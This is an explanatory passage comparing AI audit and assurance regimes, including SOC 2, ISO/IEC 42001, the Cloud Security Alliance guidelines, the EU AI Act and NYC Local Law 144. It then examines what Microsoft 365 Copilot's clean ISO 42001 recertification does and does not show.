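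### What rules and assurance schemes require

Laws and assurance schemes set their own periods, which needn't match how long a result remains true. They also examine different things.

| Rule or scheme | Whom it binds | What it examines | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Nobody by law, but customers often require it of suppliers | Controls | Over a past period, usually 3 to 12 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose certification | Management processes | Usually a three-year certificate with yearly checks |
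| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Organisations that adopt them | Controls and management processes | At least yearly and after significant changes |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Throughout the system's life |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The provider's monitoring process | Throughout the system's life |
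| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Differences in outcomes between groups | An audit no more than a year old |

**SOC 2** is a reporting scheme from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, so it could reveal that a deletion program had stopped for six weeks. But if that period ended in December and the insurer reads the report in May, nobody has tested the controls for the last five months. Suppliers often cover this gap with a "bridge letter", in which their own managers state that no important control has changed.

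A SOC 2 report may exclude the supplier's own suppliers, so a software firm could get a clean report that leaves out its model provider. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore tells auditors to obtain these reports and check whether they cover AI-specific risks.

The Alliance uses all three kinds of timing in its guidelines. It calls for an independent assessment at least once a year and a new or updated one after significant changes or emerging risks. It also calls for automated security testing in the software release process and red teaming at regular intervals. The guideline on new assessments doesn't list which changes are significant, so an auditor would have to judge whether the insurer should have treated the new claim numbers as a significant change.

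The EU AI Act has the broadest ongoing requirements, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Article 72 requires the company that puts the system on the market to collect and analyse data about its performance for as long as it is in use. A substantial modification generally requires a new conformity assessment, which is a form of audit triggered by the change.

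An amendment in force since 27 July has postponed these duties, the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An assistant that only looks up claim files is probably not high-risk, but a system that sets prices for life or health insurance would be.

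Facchini points out a gap in the Act. If a software firm's system did count as high-risk, the firm would have to monitor the system for its whole life, but the model provider would still control changes to the model. As Facchini reads the Act, it sets no notice period for those changes.

Local Law 144 has applied to hiring tools in New York City since July 2023. An independent auditor compares how often a tool selects or favourably scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The audit doesn't cover security controls or management processes. The employer can rely on the audit for up to a year, so it can remain legally current after the model behind the tool has changed.

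### Copilot's clean certificate

Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says the standard sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation develops or uses AI responsibly. Bell (2025) reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* that Microsoft 365 Copilot obtained its first certificate in March 2025. Microsoft announced a second successful audit on 28 May 2026, in a post that the Polish technology site CentrumXP reproduces.

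The auditor of Microsoft 365 Copilot recorded no failures to meet the standard and suggested no improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* (2026). Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* dates the audit to March 2026 and calls it a surveillance audit, a yearly check that normally takes place between full certifications.

Only weeks earlier, Microsoft had been fixing a customer-reported fault that let Copilot summarise confidential emails (CW1226324). The clean result could still be correct, because the auditor evaluated whether Microsoft had suitable processes for managing risk and followed them. A company can meet that standard by logging a fault, fixing it and telling customers, even though the control failed. A sceptic could reply that good processes should have caught the fault before customers did, and that an auditor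 might at least have suggested better testing. Customers can read the audit report on Microsoft's Service Trust Portal to check whether the auditor considered the incident.

The evidence behind such a certificate also differs from a test result. Microsoft describes a document that lists the standard's controls for Copilot and explains how the company's practices meet each one. This can help an auditor judge the design of those practices, but it wouldn't show whether Copilot had recently ignored a label.

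Help Net Security reports that between the two audits, GPT-5 became Copilot's default model, customers gained the option of using Claude, and Microsoft merged some steps of its internal reviews. Microsoft also brought Copilot Studio under the same management system while Datadog was finding gaps in that product's audit log. A certificate for management processes can stay valid through such changes because it isn't tied to one model, but for the same reason it reveals little about how any particular model or control behaves. Oliver Bell, a general manager at Microsoft, calls recertification "the annual proof point of continuous improvement", which is a claim about the company's processes.

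According to Collab365, the certificate also doesn't cover a customer's content, permissions or AI agents. Microsoft tells customers who want certification to have an assessor examine their own controls and use of Copilot.
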